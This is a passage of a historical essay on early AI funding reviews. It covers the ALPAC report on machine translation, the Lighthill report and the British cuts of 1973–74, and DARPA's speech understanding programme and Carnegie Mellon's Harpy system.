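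In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC held that agencies could justify paying for such research either as challenging science relevant to their mission, or because it promised early savings, better performance or an answer to an operational need. The committee judged the field by the second standard because practical hopes had motivated most of the spending.

ALPAC first asked whether anyone needed more translation. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government office that sent work to part-time translators at home, had about 4,000 people under contract and used some 300 in an average month. The Washington office of the US Employment Service had about 500 translators registered and no requests for a full-time one. Studies suggested that a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less. The committee wrote, "There is no emergency in the field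 of translation."

John Carroll, the committee's psychologist, compared three human and three machine translations of a Russian book, using 144 sentences chosen at random. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian rated the translations for clarity from 1 to 9, and no student saw two versions of the same sentence. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, while the machine translations averaged 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study". To measure accuracy, the students also judged how much a careful translation of the original added to what they had understood, and the machine versions again did worse. Raters who knew Russian ranked the translations in much the same way.

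To assess the cost and speed of machine translation, the committee relied mainly on a consultant's study of the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, which had run a translation system since February 1964. The system translated about 100,000 Russian words into English each working day, and staff then edited the output.

| Type of translation | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Delivery | Committee's grade |
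|---|---|---|---|
| JPRS translators | $21.60 | 50 pages in 15 days | Fair |
| Air Force contractors | $33 | 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words | Fair to good |
| Air Force machine with post-editors | $36 | 109 days on average | Fair |
| Unedited machine output | $7.63 | No figure | Unsatisfactory |

The Air Force's staff translators cost even more, about $40. The committee also had 23 translators translate one Russian passage and post-edit a machine version of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks. The four fastest translators produced 34% less when editing, and the four slowest produced 37% more.

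### Ability, time and price

The clarity ratings and a reading test by the American Institutes for Research both measured ability. In the reading test, people who read physics texts in unedited machine English had 29% lower comprehension than people who read human translations, and the gap was 13% after editing. The committee also gave weight to Georgetown's need for post-editors when it tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work. The committee defined machine translation as a process with no human translator or editor, and on that definition concluded that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text, and none is in immediate prospect".

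The last part of that sentence, about timing, is milder than its reputation. The committee never said that machine translation was impossible. It thought quick success "very unlikely" and quoted Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT and was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. But he said it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would have the basic knowledge it required. He had also written that the work had met a "semantic barrier", because a machine would have to understand what it was translating, which is close to Bar-Hillel's point. The committee could not give a date because nobody knew how to make a machine understand text.

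The findings on price depend little on the report's other findings. Bar-Hillel's partnership of machine and editor existed by 1964, and it was slow and expensive. Editing made up 31% of its cost, assembling the final pages 40%, and computer time only about 9%. Cheaper computers would have saved less than eliminating the editing, and even with no editing the Air Force would still have paid about $25 per thousand words, more than JPRS charged.

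Unedited output was much cheaper to produce, but it cost readers time. The committee put the saving per thousand words at

$$S = C_H - C_M - WN(T_M - T_H),$$

where $C_H$ and $C_M$ are the costs of human and machine translation, $W$ is a reader's hourly pay, $N$ is the number of readers, and $T_M$ and $T_H$ are the hours that each reader needs for the two versions. With readers paid $10 an hour and taking 0.16 hours instead of 0.08, this becomes $S = 13.97 - 0.80N$. The machine therefore saves money for up to 17 readers and loses money from the eighteenth. One agency prepared 175 copies of about 90% of the documents it had translated.

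This calculation rests on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that everyone who receives a copy reads it, although the committee worried about translations that nobody read. The second is that machine English doubles reading time, as Carroll's ratings suggested, but the other reading test found people only 21% slower. With that figure, the break-even point would move to between 65 and 85 readers. The conclusion would then hold for a document with 175 actual readers but not for one with 40.

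Price and need seem to have weighed heavily in the verdict. After quoting Yngve, the committee added, "Perhaps our attitude might be different if there were some pressing need". Its case against the research was therefore that machines lacked the necessary ability, no one knew when they would gain it, and human translators were cheap.

### Objections to the report

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, a reassessment thirty years later, agreed that the output was poor and that the committee was right to be sceptical. His main complaint was that the committee considered only the needs of US government agencies, almost entirely for Russian documents, and ignored other languages and the needs of business. The committee could answer that those agencies had asked for its advice and had paid for the research to get practical results. That is a good defence of its advice to the agencies, but the report was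 too narrow to serve as a judgment on machine translation in general, which is how much of the public and the scientific world took it.

Hutchins also objects to the committee's comparison of later translations with the 1954 Georgetown–IBM demonstration. The committee printed recent output from four systems that had translated the same Russian article on space biology, one of which rendered "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets". It put eleven of the Georgetown–IBM sentences beside this output and noted that they were more readable. Hutchins calls this unfair because the 1954 program had to handle only its own sentences, while the later ones faced text that nobody had prepared, and two of the four were still prototypes. The committee did, however, say that the early text was "simple, or selected" and call the early results "deceptively encouraging". The comparison is useless for measuring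 progress, but it does show how misleading the demonstration had been.

Researchers at Georgetown complained that the committee had not talked to them. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, quoted the project's director, R. Ross Macdonald, who thought the committee should have looked harder at places that already used machine translation. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists had regularly used unedited output over the previous two years. A manager there said they were satisfied, though "no one is raving about the grammatical beauty". The service was no cheaper than human translation, but it was much quicker. Their experience is evidence against the committee's view that unedited output was unsatisfactory, though they were few and were experts reading in their own fields.

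Macdonald admitted that exaggerated claims had soured many people on the subject. He then predicted "freely usable machine translation" within four to five years, nearly the same interval Dostert had given thirteen years earlier.

The committee's best-known figure, about $20 million of federal spending on machine translation over roughly a decade, is also doubtful. Hutchins points out that it includes $1.4 million for linguistic work at Pennsylvania that few people at the time regarded as machine translation, and the committee's own cost of $59,000. Much of the Air Force's share probably went on computer equipment. He puts the true figure for American research nearer $12–13 million.

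### What the committee wanted instead, and what happened to the money

The committee recommended two kinds of spending, one of them on practical improvements to translation, including better ways to measure quality and tools to help human translators. It admired a West German military agency in Mannheim, where a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document. In a small trial there, translators took 66% longer on average without the glossary and made a third fewer errors with it.

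The committee also wanted agencies to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, "as science", without asking for early practical results. Members of the Academy feared that readers would take the report as a reason to end this work too, so Pierce wrote a supplement. He asked for $2.5 to $3 million a year, spread over four or five centres, preferably from the NSF. That was more than agencies had been spending on machine translation, which was about $2 million a year by the committee's count.

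Hutchins holds that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years. But the decline had begun earlier. Nelson reported that sponsors had been losing faith and cutting funds for four or five years. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962, Georgetown received no new money after 1963, and Harvard's project stopped in 1964. The committee's own figures show a less steady decline. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to about $0.6 million in 1962, rose to $2 million in 1964, the year its translation system went into full operation, and fell to $0.7 million in 1965.

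The order of events fits a loss of confidence that began after Dostert's deadline had passed and Bar-Hillel had explained why the approach would not reach its goal. The committee then gave the sponsors an official reason to withdraw. A few projects continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Elsewhere, Hutchins recalls, researchers kept quiet about their interest in machine translation.

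## The Lighthill report and the British cuts of 1973–74

The ALPAC committee had judged only one application of AI, but in 1972 James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, surveyed the whole field for the Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of British university science. He finished in July, and the council published his report in 1973 with replies from four other scientists. Histories commonly attribute the collapse of British AI to the report.

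Lighthill wrote that applications for AI grants were multiplying and that the council's chairman wanted an independent opinion from outside the field. He called his report a "highly personal view", formed in two months of reading and of talking and writing to researchers. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), a study of the report's origins that draws on Lighthill's papers, found that he charged for 39 full days at £12.60 a day.

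### Automation, brains and the bridge

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose:

- Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people with machines at particular tasks, such as reading print, translating, assembling products or working out the structure of a chemical.
- Category C, computer-based study of the central nervous system, used programs as models of how brains see, remember and handle language, which scientists could compare with experiments.
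- Category B was the "bridge" between automation and brain research, and consisted of building robots. By a robot Lighthill meant any device or program that mimics human functions without doing a useful job, so a chess program counted.

Lighthill did not object to the aims of automation or brain modelling. Outsiders could understand them, and each area was closely related to other fields, automation to control engineering and brain modelling to psychology and neurobiology. In his view, robot building had no purpose of its own and deserved support only if its results helped the other two areas, which he concluded they were failing to do. Because nothing else connected automation and brain modelling, he also doubted that AI was a single field.

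Most of the criticism concerned this classification. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wrote the longest of the replies, which Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces. He proposed that B should stand for basic research into the mechanisms that can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not industry could afford them or animals used them. He also thought that most of the benefit had gone from this work to the other two categories, for example in the list-processing languages their programmers used. John McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974), made much the same complaint, that Lighthill's categories had no place for what McCarthy thought should be AI's main scientific activity, studying the structure of information and of problem solving for their own sake.

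Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory had the most to lose, compared robots to wind tunnels. The bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of bird flight is aerodynamics, and wind tunnels are equipment for testing it. Michie thought robots were likewise equipment for testing a theory of intelligence, not the bridge itself, though he admitted that the theory was still primitive. Agar found this ironic because Michie himself, in a 1964 survey for the council, had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a "bridge" with a question mark between them. Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his map, directly or indirectly, from Michie's.

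Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who broadly agreed with Lighthill, traced the disagreement to whether there are general principles of intelligence to find, which would make basic research of Sutherland's kind worth funding. Lighthill suspected that there were none. Needham expected few, but he pointed out that researchers already had at least one, the Hart–Nilsson–Raphael theorem. It gives conditions under which a program that searches for the shortest route to a goal by estimating how much of the route remains is certain to find it.

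### The disappointments, field by field

Lighthill's central chapter is called "Past disappointments". People had entered the field in the 1950s with high hopes, he wrote, and nowhere had the discoveries "produced the major impact that was then promised". He then went through the field in detail:

| Work | What Lighthill reported | Nature of the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Reading print | Good progress, after surprising difficulty | Slow |
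| Reading handwriting | "Completely out of reach" | Inability |
| Recognising speech | Success only with a very small vocabulary | Does not scale |
| Translation | Enormous sums for very little useful result | Does not scale beyond narrow subjects |
| Proving theorems | Faster computers barely help | Does not scale |
| Retrieving information | Good on narrowly defined data, disappointing on advanced research | Does not scale |
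| Teaching in ordinary language | The 1970s "are not the right decade" to start | Too early |
| Coordinating hand and eye | Formidably hard even at the level of an octopus | Inability |
| Solving problems in general | Always disappointing on actual problems | Does not scale |
| Playing chess | County club standard after 25 years | Slow, and dependent on human knowledge |

He added one general cause, the researchers' failure to recognise what combinatorial explosion implied. His version of it concerned the size of a program's store of knowledge. Suppose a program has to consider every group of three facts in its store. The number of groups for 10, 100 and 1,000 facts is

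$$\binom{10}{3}=120,\qquad \binom{100}{3}=161{,}700,\qquad \binom{1000}{3}=166{,}167{,}000.$$

If a program has to check facts in groups of three, ten times as many facts means roughly a thousand times as much work, and larger groups make the growth steeper. Lighthill found that programs succeeded only when their programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemicals from mass spectrometer readings. A general-purpose program would need such knowledge about every subject, which would make the search too large for it to handle.

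Lighthill also thought that knowledge supplied by people weakened the claim that a machine was intelligent. He said that chess programs judged positions by a formula that came entirely from human skill, while the computer added speed and reliability. McCarthy replied that experiments had shown the rules for choosing which lines of play to examine mattered more than the formula, because programs usually went wrong when they had never examined the right line. He added that researchers had known about combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. But he conceded that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general heuristics for proving theorems.

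Sutherland called Lighthill's doubts about large stores of knowledge "almost an act of faith", since nobody could know how far or how soon better heuristics would overcome the combinatorial explosion. Logically, he was right, because past failures do not prove that the next method will fail. But he also wrote that no solution was in sight to the problem of getting a program to create its own heuristics. The two men therefore agreed about what the programs of 1972 could do, but disagreed about whether the missing ability was a good reason to continue the research or to stop it.

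Lighthill also judged AI work on automation by whether it beat ordinary engineering. He cited a British automatic landing system, built with conventional control technology, whose makers had to convince the regulator that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. McCarthy answered that the system worked because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position and somebody guaranteed a clear, straight runway. He said AI would be needed only for a quite different task, such as a pilot's search for an unprepared dirt strip that might have cows on it.

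Lighthill's postscript discussed a program by Terry Winograd of MIT, the result that had done most to revive researchers' hopes. The program conversed about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, carried out orders to stack them and queried orders that were impossible or ambiguous. Lighthill admired it, but he noted that a large computer could only just sustain a slow conversation about this tiny world. He thought the combinatorial explosion would make it extremely hard to extend to a much wider one. He therefore classed the program's main contribution as psychology of language, in category C. Sutherland replied that Winograd had relied on ten years of earlier basic research, including programming languages that other people had developed for it. This objection is serious, because robot building will look unproductive if a critic assigns each of its successes to a neighbouring category.

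### Lateness was not the main charge

Lighthill's general remarks are mostly about hopes that had not come true in time, while his detailed complaints are mostly about methods that worked on small problems and failed on large ones. His argument depends more on the detailed complaints. Automation and brain modelling had also disappointed the people who entered them, though less severely, and he still recommended both. If lateness had been enough to condemn a line of research, he would have had to condemn those two as well.

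Lighthill did use missed forecasts, but only as a check on new ones. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He admitted that it might be fairer to judge the field by its achievements than by its early hopes, but he thought it wise to see how the old predictions had turned out, since people were still making similar ones. Sutherland thought the old forecasts irrelevant to the merit of the work, and said it would be remarkable if a handful of scientists had matched a million years of evolution in twenty-five years. This is a fair defence of the research, but it does little to defend the forecasters, who had predicted something like that.

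McCarthy went further than Sutherland in conceding the point. In a section of his review headed "Did We Deserve It?", he wrote that researchers occasionally invented a general scheme that was supposed to handle any problem once somebody supplied the facts, such as Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver and the more recent language PLANNER. In both cases, he wrote, belief in the scheme had led to published predictions that computers would reach certain levels by certain times. If the inventors had been right about their schemes, the goals might have been met, but "regrettably they were mistaken". On this account, the dates were wrong because the claims about the methods were wrong. McCarthy's account is better evidence than anything Lighthill wrote on the subject, because McCarthy was a founder of the field and was defending it.

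McCarthy himself was relaxed about dates. He had bet £250 that chess programs would do better than "experienced amateur" by 1978, and said he would be disappointed but not extremely surprised to lose. He could not see how to set a deadline for solving the problem after which AI as a whole would count as a disappointment.

### Lighthill's own forecast

Lighthill also made his own forecast for the next twenty-five years, to about 1997. He did not look past the end of the century because he thought such speculation would be too uncertain to guide decisions. He expected the field to split. Automation would become more specialised and move closer to the industries that used it, and brain modelling would join psychology and neurobiology. Robot building would keep missing its grander aims and lose prestige, then funding. He reported that people who studied the subject generally thought it unrealistic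 to expect highly general systems, able to learn and to handle a large store of knowledge, in the twentieth century.

Lighthill was right about general systems, and his claim that success would come from detailed knowledge of narrow subjects fits the expert systems of the following decade well. His prediction that the field would split is more doubtful. American researchers founded a national association for AI in 1979, and in Britain the council's successor accepted a plan for a major programme in 1982. Lighthill was still satisfied, and in 1986 he gave an interview that ran under the headline "The development of AI has been very much as I forecast".

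Lighthill's forecast about money covered the whole world, but he was writing for the body that paid for the British share, and he noted that its decisions could have a substantial influence in Britain. So if the money for robot building then dried up there, this would not show that he had foreseen anything.

### The protests and the televised debate

Michie's strongest procedural complaint was that Lighthill had never asked American researchers for their opinions. The report thanks about fifty people, including McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other leading Americans, but Michie said the Americans were listed because Lighthill had read their work. Agar's list of the outsiders Lighthill planned to approach supports this, since all of them were at British institutions. Michie estimated that American research was at least twenty times the size of Britain's, so the omission was large. He also complained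 that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its robot work.

In May 1973, after the report was published, Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute and ten colleagues from four American institutions wrote to the council's chairman, Brian Flowers. Another letter followed in June. Around the same time the BBC staged a televised debate at the Royal Institution in London, where Lighthill faced Michie, McCarthy and Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had worked with Michie at Edinburgh until 1970. The council had already had the report for most of a year, so the debate came too late to shape its first response and mainly brought the dispute to a wider public.

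People argued for decades about whether Lighthill was fit for the job. The civil servant Martin Lam defended the appointment around 1990, in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, as normal British practice and better than most such choices, since Lighthill's varied background made him an "inside-outsider". McCarthy (1990), in *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, still called Lighthill's three categories "eccentric" and said the field had never accepted them.

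### Had the council already made up its mind?

Flowers wrote to Lighthill in September 1971, ten months before the report was ready. Agar argues that the council gave this apparently independent inquiry a "preliminary steer". He also traces Lighthill's hostility to robot building to his career-long principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. If Agar is right, Lighthill would have objected to robot building even if its researchers had kept every promise, because they were not trying to solve a practical problem.

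Haigh goes further in Communications of the ACM and claims that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. If so, the disappointments in Lighthill's central chapter were used to justify the cut but did not cause it.

There were other reasons to be tired of Edinburgh. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) describes conflict within the department. In 1967 Michie had attracted two eminent recruits, Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had turned to the study of the mind. Gregory, who had handled much of the routine administration, left in 1970. Michie and Longuet-Higgins then fell out over who should take on that work and over access to computers, and the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group to another department. Agar also cites the sociologist James Fleck, who found that AI's publicity and light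 teaching load made it enemies in departments with heavier duties.

Cost was a further worry, as Edinburgh and Sussex both wanted expensive American hardware. Michie wanted a DEC System 10, the machine on which most American AI software ran, but called it embarrassing to have to import one. He proposed a development project to give British computers the same software, at full speed by about 1977, but thought even this would need an American machine to start with. Sutherland also wanted such a machine but advised against spending a sum like £1 million at once, because Britain had too few first-class people to use it. He thought much British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories, a judgement Michie said should be "vigorously challenged".

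Some of what Lighthill did fits Haigh's claim. In February 1972 he was in touch with Alan Cook, a professor who was about to leave Edinburgh for Cambridge, and Agar suspects that Cook briefed him frankly. The published report leaves out all of Lighthill's specific comments on British research, so readers could not see what he had told the council about Michie's laboratory. In November 1982 he wrote to the council's new chairman, John Kingman, presenting it as a benefit of the report that the reorganisation after it had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

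The council's conduct fits less neatly with the view that it merely wanted cover for a decision. A long-range panel of its own computing committee recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence, so not all its advisers wanted to be rid of the subject. The council also printed Sutherland's attack on the report and Michie's reply, and Flowers planned a follow-up group that included Sutherland as well as Needham and Lighthill. Lighthill's letter to Kingman is weak evidence about motives in 1971, because he wrote it eleven years later in defence of his own report.

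On this evidence, the council very probably hoped for a reason to refuse Edinburgh's more expensive requests. It may already have decided to cut off Michie, but this is unproven, and Haigh's wording goes beyond the "preliminary steer" that Agar claims. Disappointment also played some part. According to Bushell, the council was worried by the early 1970s that British AI was not delivering the promised results. That worry made it easier to say no to an expensive computer and a quarrelsome department.

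### What Britain cut

Lighthill made no costed recommendations for the council to carry out. Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. Chilton Computing describes a massive loss of confidence among academics and funders that lasted almost a decade, but adds that research continued. Neither source gives grant totals for the years before and after 1973, so the size of the cut is much less certain than its reputation suggests. Part of the damage may also have been money that Edinburgh and Sussex requested but never received.

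Accounts differ on how many universities kept their AI funding. The most common count is two, but some list three (Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex), and others say only that most universities lost it. The larger numbers may reflect a looser definition of AI, since Lighthill's categories encouraged people to continue similar work as psychology or automation. Edinburgh and Sussex had the two main groups before the report, and both continued working after it.

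At Edinburgh, the effects of the cuts are hard to separate from those of the quarrels among researchers. Longuet-Higgins largely sided with Lighthill in his printed reply. He agreed that AI's main justification was what it revealed about human thought, and he proposed the name "cognitive science" for such studies, but he also sympathised with Sutherland's case for basic research. His disagreement with Michie probably hastened his move to Sussex in 1974. The university continued its AI work without Michie in a central role, and he accepted early retirement in 1982.

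In the same year the council's successor had British AI reviewed again. One of the two reviewers was Needham, who had supported Lighthill in 1973 and had called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label". He and his colleague Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. A review meeting that September had also proposed a national effort on knowledge-based systems, which became part of the government's Alvey Programme.

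## The speech understanding programme, 1971–1976

In 1972 Lighthill listed speech recognition among the disappointments because programs could handle only very small vocabularies. By then ARPA was paying American laboratories to do better. Before the work began, a group of researchers had written down the ability they were aiming for and the year they hoped to reach it. One system met the target on time, in September 1976, but DARPA, as ARPA was by then called, still let the programme end.

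### The specification

A computer that understood speech would leave its users' hands free, and people talk much faster than they type. But John Pierce, who had chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, was a formidable critic of speech recognition. In 1969 he compared its attraction for funders to that of schemes "for turning water into gasoline", according to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned online history. He also argued that recognisers would stay very limited unless they understood what people were saying.

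ARPA at first wanted far more than it got. At a workshop in November 1975, Bill Woods of Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) recalled the negotiations. According to Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975), ARPA had asked a panel of experts for a system, to be ready within three years, that had a 10,000-word vocabulary and worked in real time with noisy sound and any number of speakers. The experts said this was impossible, but that they had a good chance with five years and "a reasonable set of objectives".

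Allen Newell, Simon's co-author in the ten-year predictions of 1957, chaired the panel. Its members included Woods and Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University, so some of the people who later competed to meet the target had helped to set it. In its report of May 1971, as KubeDojo quotes it, the panel gave the project "a reasonable chance of success" and said that the result would be "a research prototype". *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) reproduces the full specification, which the table compares with the results of the best system, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy.

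| Requirement | Specification, 1971 | Harpy, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Connected, without pauses between words | Met |
| Speakers | Many cooperative speakers of General American | Three men and two women |
| Sound | Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
| Adjustment | Slight tuning for each speaker, only natural adaptation by the user | 20 training sentences for each speaker |
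| Vocabulary | 1,000 words, slightly selected | 1,011 words |
| Language | Highly artificial grammar, highly constrained task | Artificial grammar for requests to find documents |
| Interaction | "Graceful" | No score |
| Accuracy | Under 10% semantic error | 5% |
| Speed | A few times real time on a machine executing 100 million instructions a second | Under a tenth of the computing allowed |
| Date | 1976, "with a moderate chance of success" | September 1976 |

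A sentence counts as a semantic error only if the computer derives the wrong request from it, so mishearing "a" as "the" may not count as one.

The panel had a good reason for allowing an artificial grammar. Early in the programme, researchers tested how well people could identify speech sounds from spectrograms, pictures of the frequencies in a recording. Woods said that the readers were wrong about 25% of the time, even though they could name several candidates. When they could also search a vocabulary by computer and use their own sense of which words go together, they identified 96% of the words. The sound alone did not contain enough information, so a program would need some knowledge of what people were likely to say. A grammar that permitted only certain sentences was an easy way to supply it.

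### How Harpy worked

Bruce Lowerre, a doctoral student of Reddy's, built Harpy after comparing two earlier Carnegie Mellon programs, Hearsay-I and Dragon. Dragon, by James Baker, represented all permitted sentences as paths through one network and searched every path. Reddy reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* (1977) that Dragon was more accurate than Hearsay-I but roughly five to ten times slower. Lowerre explains in *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976) that he kept the network, dropped Dragon's probabilities, and had Harpy follow only a few of the best paths.

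Erman and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy grammar. A speaker may say "please help me" or "please help us", or may say "please show", then "me" or "us", then "everything" or "something". That makes six permitted sentences. Before anyone spoke, a compiler prepared the network:

1. It turned the grammar into a network of words in which each route from start to finish was a permitted sentence.
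2. It replaced each word with a smaller network of the ways in which people pronounce it.
3. It adjusted the sounds at the joins, because speakers run neighbouring words together.

For the 1,011-word task, the finished network had 15,000 nodes, each standing for a speech sound, and took 13 hours of computing to compile.

When someone spoke, Harpy divided the recording into short segments and matched them to the network from left to right. Let $m(n,i)$ measure how well node $n$ fits segment $i$, with higher values for better fits. The best score of any route that reaches node $n$ at segment $i$ is then

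$$S_i(n) = m(n,i) + \max_{p \to n} S_{i-1}(p),$$

where $p$ runs over the surviving nodes that lead to $n$. After each segment, Harpy discarded every node whose score was more than a fixed margin below the best one. This technique, beam search, meant that the program typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes. In an unclear stretch of speech many routes survived and the search slowed down, while in a clear stretch it moved quickly.

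Harpy never backtracked, which limited the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had blamed for many failures. The trade-off was that it could recognise only the sentences its builders had permitted in advance.

### Harpy's rivals

Three other systems reached the final tests. Carnegie Mellon's Hearsay-II, on which Reddy also worked, consisted of separate programs for sounds, words, phrases and so on, which posted their guesses on a shared "blackboard" and built on one another's. BBN called its system HWIM, for "Hear What I Mean". The System Development Corporation (SDC) built the fourth with the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Erman and colleagues give the final results:

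| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Average choice of next word | Semantic error | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

The fourth column gives the branching factor, the average number of words that the grammar allows to come next. Hearsay-II has two figures because its builders tested it with a simpler and a more complex grammar.

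Harpy's 5% semantic error rate is about nine sentences out of 184, so luck is an unlikely explanation. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the steering committee's summary report, gives Harpy 91% accuracy on whole sentences, which is consistent with the 5% if some misheard words did not change the request. The claim is weakest on the number of speakers, since five is a generous reading of "many". In a test on spoken digits that Reddy also describes, Harpy's error rate was 2% with tuning for each speaker, 7% when 20 people used the system without individual tuning, and as much as 11% over the telephone.

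Hearsay-II's 9% error rate came from only two errors in 22 sentences. Reddy gives 16% for the same simpler grammar on about 100 sentences, so the system probably missed the target. Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, wrote that Harpy did better because it could examine more possibilities before discarding any, had better rules for the joins between words, and had received much more debugging.

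The comparison with HWIM and SDC is less fair. At each step HWIM had about six times as many words to choose from as Harpy. An experiment on Hearsay-II suggests how much this matters. With a 250-word vocabulary and a tight grammar, Hearsay-II misunderstood 5.9% of sentences. Quadrupling the vocabulary raised the error rate to 11.8%, while loosening the grammar instead raised it to 20.6%. The experiment used only 34 sentences, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

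The panel had set a vocabulary size but described the grammar only as "highly artificial", so a team could make the task much easier by restricting the grammar, without breaking any rule. In 1976 there was no agreed way to correct for differences in grammar, as Erman and colleagues admit. According to KubeDojo, researchers at IBM later called vocabulary size "practically useless as a measure of difficulty" and proposed measuring how uncertain the next word is.

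The SDC system's 76% error rate is poor evidence of what its approach could have achieved. *Speech Understanding Research* (Walker, Paxton and colleagues, 1976) reports that SDC's computer facility closed immediately after the complete system began to work, so the team could not refine it. SRI afterwards tested its own part with a simulation in place of the missing acoustic programs.

### Why there was no second programme

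Harpy was economical by the panel's standard but slow on the machine that Carnegie Mellon had. The panel had allowed about 300 million instructions for each second of speech, and Harpy needed 28 million. But KubeDojo reports that its computer executed only about 0.35 million instructions a second, so one second of speech took

$$\frac{28}{0.35} = 80 \text{ seconds}.$$

On the machine the panel had assumed, which ran 100 million instructions per second, the same work would have taken 0.28 seconds. Carnegie Mellon put the cost at about five dollars a sentence. Such a system was impractical for an office in 1976, let alone a ship.

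Reddy also acknowledged that Harpy's type of network needed a great deal of memory and did not extend easily to vocabularies above 10,000 words or to more complex grammars. He did not think this insurmountable, and his group was already building a version that kept most of the network on disk. But ARPA had originally requested a 10,000-word vocabulary, so if it still wanted that system, it had reason to doubt that Harpy would lead to it.

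These weaknesses may have made a successor harder to justify, but they did not end the programme early, as it had always been planned to last five years. At the November 1975 workshop, ten months before the final demonstration, the programme manager, Major David Carlstrom, spoke of "when the ARPA program terminates in another year". He said that funding was very strained and that the agency would probably find it hard to go on paying at the same level, although it very much wanted to keep the technology moving. DARPA was therefore preparing to spend less before it knew whether anyone would meet the target. Walker and colleagues also mention "a general reduction in ARPA funding" that had forced them to postpone work on a second subject, machinery maintenance.

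In Breaux, Curran and Huff (1977), *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application*, the proceedings of a conference held that December, the Navy's Mike Curran says that government and industry were spending more on voice technology despite the end of DARPA's programme. Over a dozen agencies were supporting such work, but the money was moving from basic research to engineering. Curran gave no totals, and he was also promoting the field. According to KubeDojo, however, American government funding for speech recognition research largely collapsed between 1975 and 1986. Both accounts could be right if sponsors were buying simple recognisers for particular jobs while paying for less research.

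According to KubeDojo, no public retrospective traces the decision to a single memo or a disappointed official. Most likely, the programme's fixed term expired when money was short, and the result was not useful enough for DARPA to find more.

### Did DARPA cancel a contract in 1974?

A popular account of the AI winters gives a more dramatic ending, in which DARPA felt duped by Carnegie Mellon and in 1974 cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. In this account, DARPA believed the university had promised a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands, but found that the program understood English only if the words came in a particular order.

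The date does not fit the programme's own record. Reddy presented Carnegie Mellon's speech research at the DARPA workshop in November 1975, and Erman and colleagues write that active work on Hearsay-II stopped at the end of 1976, when the programme ended. The other contractors were also still at work:

- SRI reported on its speech research for the agency up to March 1975 in Walker, Robinson and colleagues (1975), also titled *Speech Understanding Research*. Its last speech contract, for $307,710, ran from October 1975 to October 1976.
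- At BBN, Woods, Bates and colleagues (1974) completed a report in December 1974 on the project's first four years. Taken alone, that could look like an ending, but the company was still reporting progress to the agency in early 1976.

The programme did change course after a midpoint review in 1973, when SRI and SDC joined forces. This is only a guess, but DARPA may have cut a different Carnegie Mellon contract in 1974, when its changed rules for defence research were putting pressure on AI laboratories. Later accounts may have wrongly linked that cut to the speech project.

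The complaint about word order is better founded, because Harpy did depend on a fixed set of sentences. But the panel had told ARPA in writing that the grammar would be "highly artificial", and had specified a quiet room rather than a noisy setting like a cockpit. Some officials may still have felt let down, especially if they remembered the original request better than the final specification. Carlstrom showed no sign of disappointment in 1975, when he told the workshop that things that had not been realistic before could now be demonstrated.

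### What a met target implies

The timeline explanation, in its simplest form, does not fit this programme, because the researchers met their deadline. Reddy called the result "one of the few examples in AI research of a five year prediction" that came true on time and within budget. He was hardly a neutral judge, since he had helped to set the target and then met it, but the figures largely support him. The unrealistic three-year schedule came from ARPA, and the researchers talked the agency out of it. Their forecast was accurate because they had reduced the ability they aimed for until it fitted the time available, and a military user would have needed much of what they gave up.

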